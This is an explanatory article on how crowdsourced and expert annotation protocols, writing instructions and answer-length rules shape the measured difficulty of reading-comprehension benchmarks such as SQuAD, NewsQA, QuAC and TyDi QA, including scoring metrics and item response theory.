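# How crowdsourced and expert-written annotation shapes the difficulty of reading-comprehension benchmarks

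## What makes a reading-comprehension benchmark difficult, and how is difficulty measured?

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of texts and questions that researchers use to measure how well a computer system understands what it reads. The system receives a passage and a question about it, and returns an answer. A program compares that answer with the gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. Some benchmarks take their questions from school exams or search-engine logs, but many use questions written specially for them. The writers are often crowd workers, whom researchers hire through an online platform for short paid tasks and who usually have no training in the subject. Other projects use expert writers with relevant training, such as teachers, lawyers or scientists.

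Crowdworkers and expert writers both work under a protocol, the rules for writing, paying for, checking and filtering questions. Many protocols include validation, in which people other than the writer answer or judge a question before the researchers accept it. Changing one of these rules may make the questions harder, or it may only make more of the gold answers wrong. A model's score falls in either case, so the choice of difficulty measure matters a good deal.

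### Three answer formats

A span answer is a continuous stretch of words copied from the passage. In multiple choice, the system picks one of several options, and the wrong options are called distractors. In the free-text format, the system writes an answer in its own words.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, compared 12 datasets across the three formats. Span questions are the easiest to produce in bulk, but their answers have to appear in the passage, so they rarely require arithmetic, logic or an understanding of the whole passage. Listing every acceptable span is also hard. For example, the gold answer to one question about the name of a flight is "93", although "Flight 93" would be equally acceptable.

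Multiple-choice questions are trivial to score and can test more than span questions, whose answers are taken verbatim from the passage. In a small hand-labelled sample from RACE, a set of English-exam questions, about a third required the reader to understand the general context or terms such as "the author", compared with none of the sampled span questions. However, good distractors, the wrong options, take considerable effort to write. Free-text questions don't restrict the answer, but automatic metrics are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

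The format also determines the score a system can get by guessing. Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options and produces the right words about 1% of the time on the span benchmark SQuAD. A score of 60% is therefore further above chance on SQuAD than on a four-option test.

### The SQuAD protocol from start to finish

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is the best-known span benchmark. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it with crowd workers.

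To collect passages, they first drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank (a measure of importance based on links between pages). They split the articles into paragraphs, removed images, figures and tables, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215. Some shorter paragraphs remain in the dataset. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), who later repeated the procedure, report in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that the 500-character rule was introduced only midway through collection.

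Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, then wrote the questions. They had to live in the United States or Canada and have completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks, with an acceptance rate of 97%. They earned $9 an hour. The instructions asked them to spend about four minutes on each paragraph and write up to five questions. On-screen text encouraged them to write all five, describing three or four as acceptable but "worse". A worker who wrote five questions in four minutes had an average of 48 seconds to write each question and mark its answer, and earned 12 cents for it.

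Workers saw a reminder above every paragraph to avoid its words and phrases, along with encouragement to ask hard questions. The interface disabled copy and paste on the paragraph. Workers could look at a sample paragraph with good and bad questions and explanations of why each was good or bad. They typed each question into a text field and then highlighted the smallest segment of the paragraph that answered it.

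For the development and test sets, which together hold a fifth of the articles, other crowd workers supplied at least two more answers to each question. They saw the paragraph and its questions and selected the shortest span that answered each one, at a suggested speed of five questions in two minutes. They could leave a question unmarked if no span answered it, and at least one worker did so for 2.6% of the questions. The researchers used the extra answers as alternative gold answers and to estimate human performance. In version 1.1, they filtered out malformed answers and dropped articles that averaged fewer than two questions per paragraph.

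The first release held 107,785 questions, or about 4.6 per paragraph, so most workers evidently reached the quota or came close. Apart from the on-screen encouragement, the protocol neither rewarded hard questions nor checked for them.

### Exact match and token F1

Span benchmarks usually report two scores. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer has the same wording as a gold answer. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words (the tokens):

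precision = shared words / words in the system's answer

recall = shared words / words in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The official scoring script, hosted on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, first converts both answers to lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several gold answers, the script keeps the highest score. It then averages the scores over all questions.

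Suppose the gold answer is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough". After the script removes "the", the system's answer has four words, two of which are in the gold answer. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 0.67. Exact match is 0. Now suppose the gold answer is "19 October 1512" and the system returns "19 October 1521". This answer is wrong, but its F1 is also 0.67 because two of its three words match and neither metric considers meaning.

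This affects people as well as models. To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each test question as a system's answer and scored it against the others. People got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most mismatches came from extra or missing words, as in the monsoon example, rather than from real disagreement about the answer.

### The human–model gap and the high-agreement subset

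A low model score alone does not prove that a benchmark is difficult. In a hypothetical example, people score 95 and a model scores 85 on one benchmark, while people score 80 and the same model scores 75 on a second. Judged by the model's scores alone, the second is ten points harder, but the human–model gap (human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same questions) is 10 points on the first and only 5 on the second. These averages don't show why people missed a fifth of the second benchmark's questions. If a fifth of its gold answers are wrong, even a perfect reader would score about 80, and the model could gain only about 5 points. If the questions are very demanding instead, the model may have much more room to improve.

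The human–model gap also depends on which people provide the human score. In SQuAD's first release, crowd workers scored 90.5 F1 on the development questions. The graduate students and postdocs among Miller and colleagues averaged 95.1 on a sample of development questions, after practising on 500 others and checking their answers. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different releases of the dataset, but training the humans can clearly add a few points to the gap.

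Researchers can remove doubtful questions by looking only at the high-agreement subset, the questions on which most or all validators chose the same answer. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) collected ten validators' answers for each of about 500 multiple-choice questions per protocol. Four of the ten, together with the question's writer, voted on the gold answer. The majority choice of the other six was the human answer, so nobody's vote counted toward both answers. The researchers then repeated the comparison on questions where at least four in five agreed, and again where agreement was unanimous.

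Counting only the questions on which validators agree unanimously can change the measured gap between people and models. On one dataset, people led a model named UnifiedQA by 3.0 points across all the questions that had ten validators, and by 6.7 points on the unanimous ones. The human score rose from 92.8 to 99.3, while the model's rose much less. Some of the human improvement is automatic, because selecting questions on which people agree raises the human score. The restriction also removed 193 of the 464 questions. Validators sometimes make mistakes on questions that are clear but hard, so some of those removed were probably among the hardest in the set. Requiring high agreement is a good way to exclude ambiguous questions, but the questions that remain are not a random sample of the benchmark.

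### Partial-input tests

A question may look difficult and still be guessable. In a partial-input test, researchers hide the passage or the question from a model and check whether it can still find the answer. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran such tests on five benchmarks in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They kept the models' design unchanged but paired passages with random questions or replaced passages with gibberish that still contained the candidate answers.

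Models can answer some benchmark questions without reading the passage. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one model got 52.5% right with the story and 55.7% without it. On SQuAD, a model needed both the passage and the question to do well. It scored 79.1 F1 with both, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question.

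The 4.0 is less impressive than it looks, because a system that must copy its answer from the passage can do little without the passage. Removing only part of the input is more informative. Sugawara and colleagues kept the SQuAD passages whole and gave a model only the first few words of each question. Their model scored 77.2 F1 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four words and 25.0 with the first two. A model hardly needs the rest of a question that begins with "When" if the passage contains only one date.

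A high score on a partial input is therefore strong evidence that a question is easier than it appears. A low score is weaker evidence that it is as hard as it appears, because it rules out only one kind of shortcut. A model may still answer by matching words between the question and the passage.

### Item response theory

Accuracy is an average over questions. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, instead estimates how difficult each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many test-takers, who may be people or models. The common three-parameter version is:

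P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that a given test-taker answers a given question correctly.
- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, P is exactly halfway between c and 1.
- a is the question's discrimination: how sharply P rises as ability passes b.
- c is the guessing parameter, the value that P approaches for a very weak test-taker.

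For a four-option question with c = 0.25, a = 1 and b = 1, and a test-taker of ability θ = 0, the exponent −a(θ − b) is 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72, P = 0.25 + 0.75/3.72, or about 0.45. For a stronger test-taker with θ = 2, P is about 0.80. If the discrimination a were 2 instead of 1, the probabilities would be about 0.34 and 0.91, and the question would separate the two test-takers much better.

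In practice, the guessing parameter c need not equal one divided by the number of options. Nangia and colleagues fitted the formula to their four-option questions and got values of c from 0.03 to 0.74. A value far above 0.25 means even weak models tend to find the answer, perhaps from a surface clue. A value far below 0.25 can arise when a distractor attracts weak models.

Item response theory needs many test-takers of varied ability. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, used 18 language models, each saved at five stages of training, which gave 90 sets of answers to the questions in 29 datasets. They included weak and half-trained models because strong models alone can give a poor fit. For each question, they also computed how steeply P, the probability of a correct answer, was still rising at the best model's ability, to estimate how well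 the question would distinguish slightly better models. Across the 22 datasets with human scores, this measure had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human–model gap. The two evidently measure different things, so a benchmark can score high on one and low on the other.

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so difficulty values from two studies can't be compared unless the same fit covers both. Difficulty is also relative to whoever took the test. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 language models with human test-takers on real exam questions. Agreement was best on intermediate-level English reading questions, where the correlation between a model's confidence in the right answer and the share of people who got it right ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Agreement seems to be weaker still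 for discrimination. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.231 between discrimination values from 42 models' answers and those from people's, among questions at the same proficiency level. Difficulty scores based on models' answers are therefore a fairly poor guide to what people find hard.

When a gold answer is wrong and strong models give a different one, the three-parameter formula can only represent the question as very difficult or as poor at discriminating. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with a fourth parameter, a ceiling on P that may be below 1, which lets them distinguish most such questions from hard ones.

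### Four reasons for a low score

A model may score badly because the questions need more reasoning, because of the text, because the scoring rule rejects acceptable answers, or because the gold answers are faulty. People usually mean only the first when they call a question difficult, and it is the hardest of the four to isolate.

Sugawara and colleagues tried to isolate reasoning by selecting a "hard" part of each dataset, made up of questions that their model could not answer from the question's first two words and whose answer was not in the sentence sharing the most words with the question. In SQuAD, 15.7% of the questions qualified, and the model's F1 on them was 45.2, compared with 77.2 overall. Part of that drop results from the selection method, which relied partly on the model's own failures. Their hand-labelling is better evidence, because the labeller did not know whether a question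 came from the easy or the hard part. Hard questions needed outside knowledge more often in 10 of the 12 datasets, and needed several sentences at once more often in 10 of the 12. The figures for any one dataset are uncertain, though, because the labelling covered only 30 questions from each part. In SQuAD, 23% of valid easy questions and 48% of valid hard ones needed outside knowledge, but the hard ones needed several sentences slightly less often.

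Miller and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment on how the source text affects difficulty. They repeated the SQuAD protocol with the same interface, instructions, worker requirements and inflation-adjusted pay. On new Wikipedia articles, more than 100 existing models scored within 1.5 F1 points of their old results on average, so the protocol yields much the same difficulty when repeated. The researchers then changed only the source of the passages. Models lost an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. XLNet, the strongest model, had equalled the human score of 95.1 on the original SQuAD but was 10 points behind the human score on the reviews.

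Workers write somewhat different questions about a product review than about an encyclopaedia article, but this explains little of the drop in model scores. On Reddit, the change in answer types predicted only 2 to 3 of the 14 points lost. Human scores hardly fell, so the most likely explanation is that the new texts were unfamiliar to the models, most of which had learned the task from Wikipedia. Model scores on two benchmarks with different passages can thus differ by more than ten points even when the question-writing rules are the same.

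The scoring rule can also strongly affect how difficult a benchmark appears. In the original SQuAD study, the same human answers scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. The study's own model, a simple statistical classifier, chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time but matched the gold wording only 40% of the time, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong words within the right sentence. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that, for span questions, exact match and F1 track human judgments of correctness less closely than a language model acting as judge does.

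Faulty gold answers are harder to count because identifying them takes judgment. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 6.1% of a sample of 192 SQuAD questions as ambiguous or wrongly answered. Miller and colleagues applied the same categories to another 192 and found 1.6%. They also removed bad questions and answers by hand from two of their new test sets. Models' F1 scores rose by 0.86 points on the Wikipedia set and fell by 0.09 on the Amazon set, so bad questions cannot account for the 17-point drop on Amazon reviews.

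## How do the writing instructions shape the questions?

Crowd workers learn what a benchmark requires mainly from its instructions, which usually contain a short task description and several sample questions. The samples probably influence workers more than researchers intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 language benchmarks, most of them for question answering, and found that workers often wrote questions worded like the samples.

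### Sample questions and the patterns workers repeat

The researchers found each benchmark's dominant pattern by reading its sample questions and noting every recurring sequence of two or more words. They merged sequences with similar meanings or wording and kept the most frequent one. For example, all three sample questions for one part of MC-TACO, a benchmark about time, contained the words "how long did". The researchers broadened this to "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "does", and searched the collected questions for that pattern.

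On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of a benchmark's sample questions and in 60.5% of the questions that workers wrote. Quoref tests whether a system can tell that different expressions refer to the same person or thing. About 36% of its sample questions asked for a name, with wording such as "What is the name", as did 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. In DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, 70% of the sample questions and 62.5% of the workers' questions asked "How many" field goals, yards, points, touchdowns or years.

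These counts alone don't prove that workers copied the samples. Many of DROP's passages describe American football games, so workers would have asked about field goals anyway. Some of the patterns are also very general. For MultiRC, a benchmark whose questions require information from several sentences, the pattern was "What" followed by an auxiliary verb. Only one of its seven samples had this form, compared with about 40% of the collected questions, and many English questions begin that way.

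Parmar and colleagues ran an experiment in which ten graduate students in language processing wrote five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with and without sample questions. For the MC-TACO task, 68% of questions used "how long" when the instructions included samples and 38% when they didn't. For the Quoref task, removing the samples cut the share of questions using "What is the name" from 32% to 8%. The students also varied their wording more without samples, using ten patterns instead of four for MC-TACO and nine instead of five for Quoref. The experiment was very small, and graduate students may not behave like crowd workers. Still, it suggests that samples account for most of the name questions in Quoref, while "how long" is partly the natural way to ask about duration.

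The researchers then tested whether the patterns affect scores. They trained models on seven of the benchmarks, once on only the training items that contained the dominant pattern and once on all of them. They scored each model separately on test items with and without the pattern. The F1 scores below come from T5-base, a general text model, except on DROP, where the researchers used NumNet+, a model with special components for arithmetic. ROPES, also in the table, requires a reader to apply a cause-and-effect relationship from the passage to a new situation.

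| Benchmark | Trained on pattern items: test items with pattern | Trained on pattern items: test items without | Trained on all items: test items with pattern | Trained on all items: test items without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 75.7 | 31.8 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| Quoref | 85.9 | 66.0 | 86.7 | 73.1 |
| MultiRC | 40.5 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| ROPES | 57.0 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 48.7 |
| Average of all seven | 55.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 | 52.4 |

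Parmar and colleagues report these differences as relative drops. The average score fell from 55.9 to 42.2, which is 13.7 points, or 24.5% of the higher score. When the models were trained on all the data, the average relative drop shrank to 7.1%, and on DROP the items without the pattern became slightly easier than those with it.

The drop was also smaller for T5-large, a bigger version of the same model, at 8.3% after training on pattern items and 2.6% after training on all the data. The averages for the two sizes aren't quite comparable, because only the smaller model's average includes DROP. Without DROP, the smaller model's relative drops are about 16% and 10%, so size still seems to help. But it didn't help BART, another text model, where the drop after training on all the data was 10.5% for the base version and 10.4% for the large one.

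Items without the pattern may be harder for unrelated reasons. A question that asks for a name, for instance, leaves only the few names in the passage as candidates. Comparing scores on the same test items under the two kinds of training avoids this problem, because the items' difficulty stays the same. In DROP, scores on items without the pattern rose from 31.8 to 78.9 when the model trained on everything, while scores on items with the pattern hardly changed. More training data could explain the improvement, but it would presumably have raised the scores on pattern items too. More likely, a model that has practised only "How many" questions hasn't learned to answer other kinds.

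So sample questions can make a benchmark easier for models that train on its training set, though usually not by much if they use the whole set. Even T5-large is tiny by 2026 standards, and current models often answer benchmark questions without any such training, so they have less chance to learn the pattern. The samples also narrow what a benchmark covers, however good the model is. A high score on Quoref, for example, mostly reflects the ability to find the right name.

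### Writing with the passage in view

Workers also take wording from the passage. SQuAD's workers could see the paragraph as they wrote, along with the reminder to avoid its wording. A writer can then choose part of a sentence as the answer and turn the rest into a question. Even if the writer changes several words, the names and technical terms usually stay, which makes the sentence containing the answer easy to find.

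Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, measured how much this helps, using a rule that involves no understanding at all. The rule gives each sentence in the passage a score:

score = sum of the weights of the words that the sentence shares with the question

The rule gives more weight to words that occur in fewer sentences and selects the sentence with the highest score. On SQuAD's development questions, it found the sentence containing the answer 79.4% of the time. SQuAD paragraphs have only about five sentences, so the researchers made the task harder by joining neighbouring paragraphs from the same article. With nine paragraphs joined, or about 40 sentences, the rule still found the right sentence 71.0% of the time.

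Sugawara and colleagues found that this overlap also makes questions easier for trained models. They identified the sentence that shared the most words with each question and checked whether it contained the answer, which it did for 76.3% of SQuAD questions. The model's F1 was 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. On TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with Wikipedia text, the scores were 65.1 and 45.2. The advantage disappeared on the multiple-choice questions in RACE, where accuracy was 40.8% when the answer was in the most similar sentence and 43.3% when it wasn't. A reader who has found the right sentence has little left to do in a span question but still has to compare the sentence with four options in a multiple-choice question.

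Sugawara and colleagues combined this check with the two-word test to select the hard part of each of their 12 datasets. The hard part ranged from 12.5% of MS MARCO, a set of search-engine queries, to 66.4% of ARC's harder set of science-exam questions. Model scores fell on the hard part of every dataset, but by very different amounts. The score fell from 43.7 to 39.6 on NarrativeQA, whose questions are about summaries of stories, and accuracy fell from 42.7% to 23.5% on RACE.

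The largest falls in accuracy are misleading. On MCTest, a set of children's stories with four-option questions, accuracy fell from 34.3% to 4.3%, whereas genuinely difficult questions would only lower it to the guessing rate of 25%. The selection method caused this result, because the model made little use of the question beyond the first two words and so mostly repeated its earlier failures.

The hand labels are more informative about why the questions differ. Matching words between the question and the passage was enough for 59% of the valid easy questions and 22% of the hard ones in the SQuAD sample, and for 89% and 45% in MS MARCO. The pattern was reversed in NewsQA, at 43% and 67%, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent labelling and to the many ambiguous questions they had to leave out. Across the span and free-text datasets, the model's score correlated at 0.27 with the word-matching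 label and −0.29 with the label for outside knowledge. These correlations are modest, so word overlap is only one of several things that make a question easy.

Weighting the easy and hard samples by the size of the two groups, word matching was enough for roughly 84% of the valid questions in MS MARCO, compared with 53% in SQuAD. This is a little surprising, because people who type search queries haven't seen the passage. The overlap probably arises because search engines favour pages that contain the words of the query. The samples are small, but they suggest that researchers need to consider how they choose the passage as well as what the question writer sees.

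### Hiding the passage from the writer

Several benchmarks try to prevent overlap by having people write questions before they read the passage. The protocols differ in how much the writer sees:

| Benchmark | What the question writer saw | Questions with no answer in the text | Human F1 | Model F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Headline and summary points of a news article | 9.5% | 69.4 | 50.1 |
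| QuAC | Title of a section and first paragraph of the article | 20.2% | 81.1 | 60.1 |
| TyDi QA (English part) | First 100 characters of an article | 50% | 54.4 | 44.0 |
| Natural Questions | No text: the questions are search-engine queries | – | 57 | – |

Each score dates from its benchmark's release, except the Natural Questions score, which comes from the TyDi QA study. Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the researchers scored answers differently. For example, the NewsQA scores leave out unanswerable questions, while the QuAC scores include credit for recognising them.

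NewsQA divided the work among three groups of crowd workers. The first group read a CNN article's headline and summary points and wrote up to three questions about the article. The researchers rejected questions that shared too many words with the summary. The second group read the full article and highlighted an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. When workers in the second group disagreed, a third group chose the best answer or rejected all of them.

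The word-matching rule found the right sentence 79.4% of the time on SQuAD but 35.4% of the time on NewsQA. Length doesn't explain most of this gap, because the rule still reached 71.0% on SQuAD text with 40 sentences, and NewsQA articles have about 30. Trischler and colleagues also labelled 1,000 questions from each dataset by hand. A third of the NewsQA questions required inference or combining several sentences, compared with a fifth of the SQuAD questions. Word matching was enough for 32.7% of the NewsQA questions and 39.8% of the SQuAD ones, a difference of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 44 points for the rule's accuracy.

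NewsQA was harder than SQuAD for people as well as for models. The same four English speakers scored 80.7 F1 on SQuAD and 69.4 on NewsQA, a fall of 11.3 points. On the same questions, a model fell 18.4 points, from 68.5 to 50.1, so the gap between them grew by only about 7 points. News text is unlikely to explain much of the model's fall, since models' scores fell little on newspaper articles in Miller and colleagues' experiment. The length of the articles may explain some of it. Ambiguity probably explains some of the human fall. In the NewsQA sample that Sugawara and colleagues labelled, 43% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones were ambiguous, compared with 3% and 13% in SQuAD.

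In *QuAC*, Choi, He and colleagues (2018) collected questions through conversations between two crowd workers. A "student" tried to learn about a hidden section of a Wikipedia article by questioning a "teacher" who could read it. The teacher answered each question with a span from the section or said there was no answer, and the student used the reply to choose the next question. The conversation ended after twelve answered questions, after more than two unanswerable ones, or when either worker stopped.

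Here too, simple text matching did badly. A program that chose the sentence closest in meaning to the question scored 20.8 F1, slightly less than the 22.5 it could get by always replying "no answer". The best model scored 60.1, or 21 points below people. The same type of model had come within about 6 points of people on SQuAD. However, Choi and colleagues left out the roughly 10% of questions with the lowest human agreement. When they included all the questions, the gap was 16.9 points.

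Much of QuAC's difficulty comes from the conversation rather than the hidden text. In a sample of 100 questions, 86 made sense only in context, such as a question about what "he" did next. A version of the model that ignored the earlier questions and answers scored 50.2, about ten points less than the best version. CoQA also consists of conversations, but both partners can see the passage. Its answers average 2.7 words, compared with about 15 in QuAC, and many are names or short noun phrases. Writers who can see the text apparently tend to ask for details they have already noticed, while those who can't see it ask broader questions.

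TyDi QA covers 11 languages and gives writers the least text of the three specially written benchmarks. In *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) showed annotators the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write questions that they really wanted answered and that the snippet didn't answer. The snippet served only as inspiration, so someone who read that an apple is a fruit might ask which disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then ran a Google search for each question and had annotators look for an answer in the top Wikipedia result.

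TyDi QA measured overlap by counting the words that each question shared with the 200 characters around its answer, ignoring the 100 most common words. Its English questions shared 0.38 words on average, while those in XQuAD, which come from SQuAD, shared 1.52, four times as many. TyDi QA's questions are also shorter, at about 7 words compared with 11 in SQuAD, so they have fewer words to share. After adjusting for length, SQuAD still has more than twice as much overlap. The pattern is similar in Arabic and Russian, but XQuAD's questions in those languages are translations, which may affect the wording.

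When writers don't know what the text contains, many of their questions have no answer in it. In TyDi QA, the share of questions without an answer passage ranged from 24% in Arabic to 76% in Kiswahili, mostly because the amount of Wikipedia content varies by language. Annotators also labeled some questions "no answer" by mistake. Trained linguists who checked a sample of 200 Finnish and Russian questions agreed with 85% of these labels and found that the annotators had missed an answer in the other 15%.

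Clark and colleagues argue that questions are artificially easy when their writers can see the answer. They point out that in 2020, models had mostly solved SQuAD and CoQA, whose question writers saw the text, but not QuAC or Natural Questions, whose writers didn't. The evidence on overlap supports part of this argument, but the unsolved benchmarks also had longer texts, more unanswerable questions and less consistent gold answers. On the short answers in Natural Questions, a single person scored only 57 F1 against five other people's answers. Combining the judgments of 25 annotators raised the estimate of human performance by about 15 points, so much of the difficulty is in guessing which answer other people would choose.

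A simpler version of TyDi QA helps separate these causes. It leaves out the unanswerable questions and gives the model only the passage that contains the answer. In English, the model's score rose from 44.0 to 76.8 and the human score from 54.4 to 84.2, so the gap fell from about 10 points to 7. Across the other languages, the gap fell from about 20 points to 12, although the simpler version has two fewer languages and uses a different score. Searching a long article and deciding whether it contains an answer therefore account for a large part of the difficulty. The questions themselves, with their lower overlap, may account for much of the rest.

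Hiding the passage from question writers can also make questions vague. Clark and colleagues give the example "What is sugar made from?", which could be about plants or about chemistry. A writer who had just read a passage on sugar cane would probably have made clear which was meant. Such questions are realistic, because people ask them of search engines, but their vagueness lowers scores without requiring better reading.

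### Prescribing the type of question

Researchers can tell writers what kind of question to ask instead of limiting what they see. Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) wanted the questions in *Cosmos QA* to require combining a passage with common sense. They gave crowd workers short passages from personal blogs and suggested four categories of question: causes of events, effects of events, plausible facts about people or things, and what would happen if circumstances were different. Workers wrote up to two questions per passage, along with correct and incorrect answers.

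The workers mostly followed the researchers' instructions. In a sample of 500 questions, 93.8% required common sense, and more than 83% of the correct answers weren't stated in the passage. The best model answered 68.4% of questions correctly, while the majority vote of three crowd workers was correct on 94.0% of a 200-question sample.

Yet the categories also made the questions predictable. The researchers tested BERT, a language model, with different parts of the input hidden. It scored 67.1% with everything visible, 64.5% without the question, 55.9% without the passage, and 40.3% with only the answer options. Huang and colleagues explain that so many questions ask why an event happened, or what happened before or after it, that a model can often guess the question from the passage and the options. The questions were still hard for BERT, which scored far below people, but the difficulty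 is mostly in judging which option fits the story, and the wording of the question adds little.

QuAIL uses a stricter version of the same approach. Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020), in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, required every writer to produce one question of each of nine types for every text. Three types depend on the text alone and cover facts, the order of events, and the identity of characters. Five need outside knowledge and cover causes, characters' qualities, characters' beliefs, what happens next, and how long events last. Questions of the ninth type are unanswerable. Every question also has the option "not enough information", so the reader has to decide whether the text, outside knowledge or neither is enough.

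Getting writers to follow such instructions was the hardest part. The researchers tried having computer science students correct the crowd workers' questions, and also tried an automatic check that accepted a question only if it contained certain keywords. A question about the order of events, for example, had to include a word such as "before", "after" or "when". In a sample of 180 questions from each procedure, 11.7% were of the wrong type after the students' corrections, compared with 6.7% after the keyword check. The keyword check left more faulty answers (16.7% compared with 11.1%), but the researchers chose it for most of the texts because it was faster and gave more varied questions. Some question types remained unreliable under either procedure. About a quarter of the questions meant to make the reader work out whom a pronoun referred to were ordinary "who" questions.

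The best system on the most similar earlier dataset lost up to 30% in accuracy on QuAIL. The two datasets differ in their texts as well as their instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the nine question types. Human agreement is more revealing because Rogers and colleagues measured it for each type, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two volunteers' answers agreed with the writers' at 0.75 on factual questions, but only 0.32 on questions about how long events last and 0.25 on unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the questions that need outside knowledge, agreement on the unanswerable ones rose to 0.83. The volunteers could recognise when the text had no answer, but not when the researchers wanted a sensible guess. The figures are rough because the 180 questions were spread over nine types, but this difference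 is too large to ignore. Some of the difficulty comes from mixing the types in one test.

### Asking for questions that have no answer

SQuAD 2.0 shows how much a single instruction can change scores. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can choose the span that looks most relevant. For SQuAD 2.0, described in *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) asked crowd workers to write up to five questions per paragraph that were impossible to answer from it. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting that it doesn't name. A worker asked for the treaty's name, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer.

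The researchers also showed workers the existing SQuAD questions about each paragraph, so that the unanswerable questions they wrote would resemble the answerable ones. Otherwise, a model might have learned to recognise unanswerable questions by their style.

The strongest model tested scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where about half of the test questions were unanswerable. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0. The human score hardly changed, from 91.2 to 89.5, so the gap between humans and the model grew from 5.4 to 23.2 points. This growth is somewhat exaggerated, because the old human score came from one person's answers and the new one from a majority vote of nearly five people on average. But that explains only a small part of the growth, since the model's own score fell by 19.5 points.

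A further comparison shows that the instructions had an effect beyond the presence of unanswerable questions. The researchers kept SQuAD's answerable questions and used programs to add similar numbers of unanswerable ones. One program paired questions with the wrong paragraph from the same article, and another changed names, numbers and other words in existing questions. The researchers then trained and tested the same types of model on each version. The best model scored 83.0 with the mismatched paragraphs, 89.6 with the edited questions and 67.6 with the questions crowd workers had written. The articles, answerable questions and models were the same each time, so the difference of at least 15 points comes from how people and programs produced the unanswerable questions.

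The plausible wrong answers seem to be an important reason. About half of the models' wrong answers to unanswerable questions matched the plausible answer the worker marked, as did about half of people's wrong answers. Faulty labels explain much less, since 7 of 100 sampled questions labeled unanswerable had an answer.

NewsQA's unanswerable questions arose naturally, because their writers didn't know what the article contained. But they made up only 9.5% of the dataset. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang examined some and found that several had answers, while others asked for things a span of text can't provide, such as a summary of the article. Asking writers directly for unanswerable questions produced far more of them and ensured that most were hard to tell apart from answerable ones. These questions are less natural, though, since few people would ask something they know the text can't answer.

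## How do limits on answer length change the scores?

Most protocols also restrict the answers. Some set a maximum number of words, while others call for the shortest answer that works or accept only a span, a number or a date. These rules change what writers can ask, because a few words are enough for a name or a date but rarely for a reason. They also change how much a small error lowers the score, because adding a word to a short answer reduces token F1 much more than adding one to a long answer.

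### Length rules and the questions they allow

In FairytaleQA, the benchmark in *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them* (2022), writers had to give the shortest possible answer, as SQuAD's workers did, but could use their own words when the story didn't state the answer. *SearchQA* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) took questions from the quiz show Jeopardy! and kept only those with answers of up to three words. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) asked crowd workers for complete sentences in their own words, but explicitly allowed a single word or a short phrase. Two benchmarks about privacy policies, PolicyQA and PrivacyQA, have much longer answers.

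| Benchmark | What counts as an answer | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Smallest span that answers the question | Usually a few words |
| SearchQA | Up to three words | 1.5 |
| Natural Questions, open-domain version | Up to five words | – |
| NarrativeQA | Free text | 4.7 |
| FairytaleQA | Shortest possible span or free text | 7.2 |
| PolicyQA | Span from a privacy policy | 13.5 |
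| PrivacyQA | All relevant sentences in a privacy policy | 139.6 |

Answer length depends on more than the rule writers are given. FairytaleQA's writers had to be as brief as possible and averaged 7.2 words per answer, while NarrativeQA's were allowed full sentences and averaged 4.7. SearchQA's limit probably removed few questions, because Jeopardy! answers are already short. Kočiský and colleagues found that 80% had one or two words and 99% had five or fewer.

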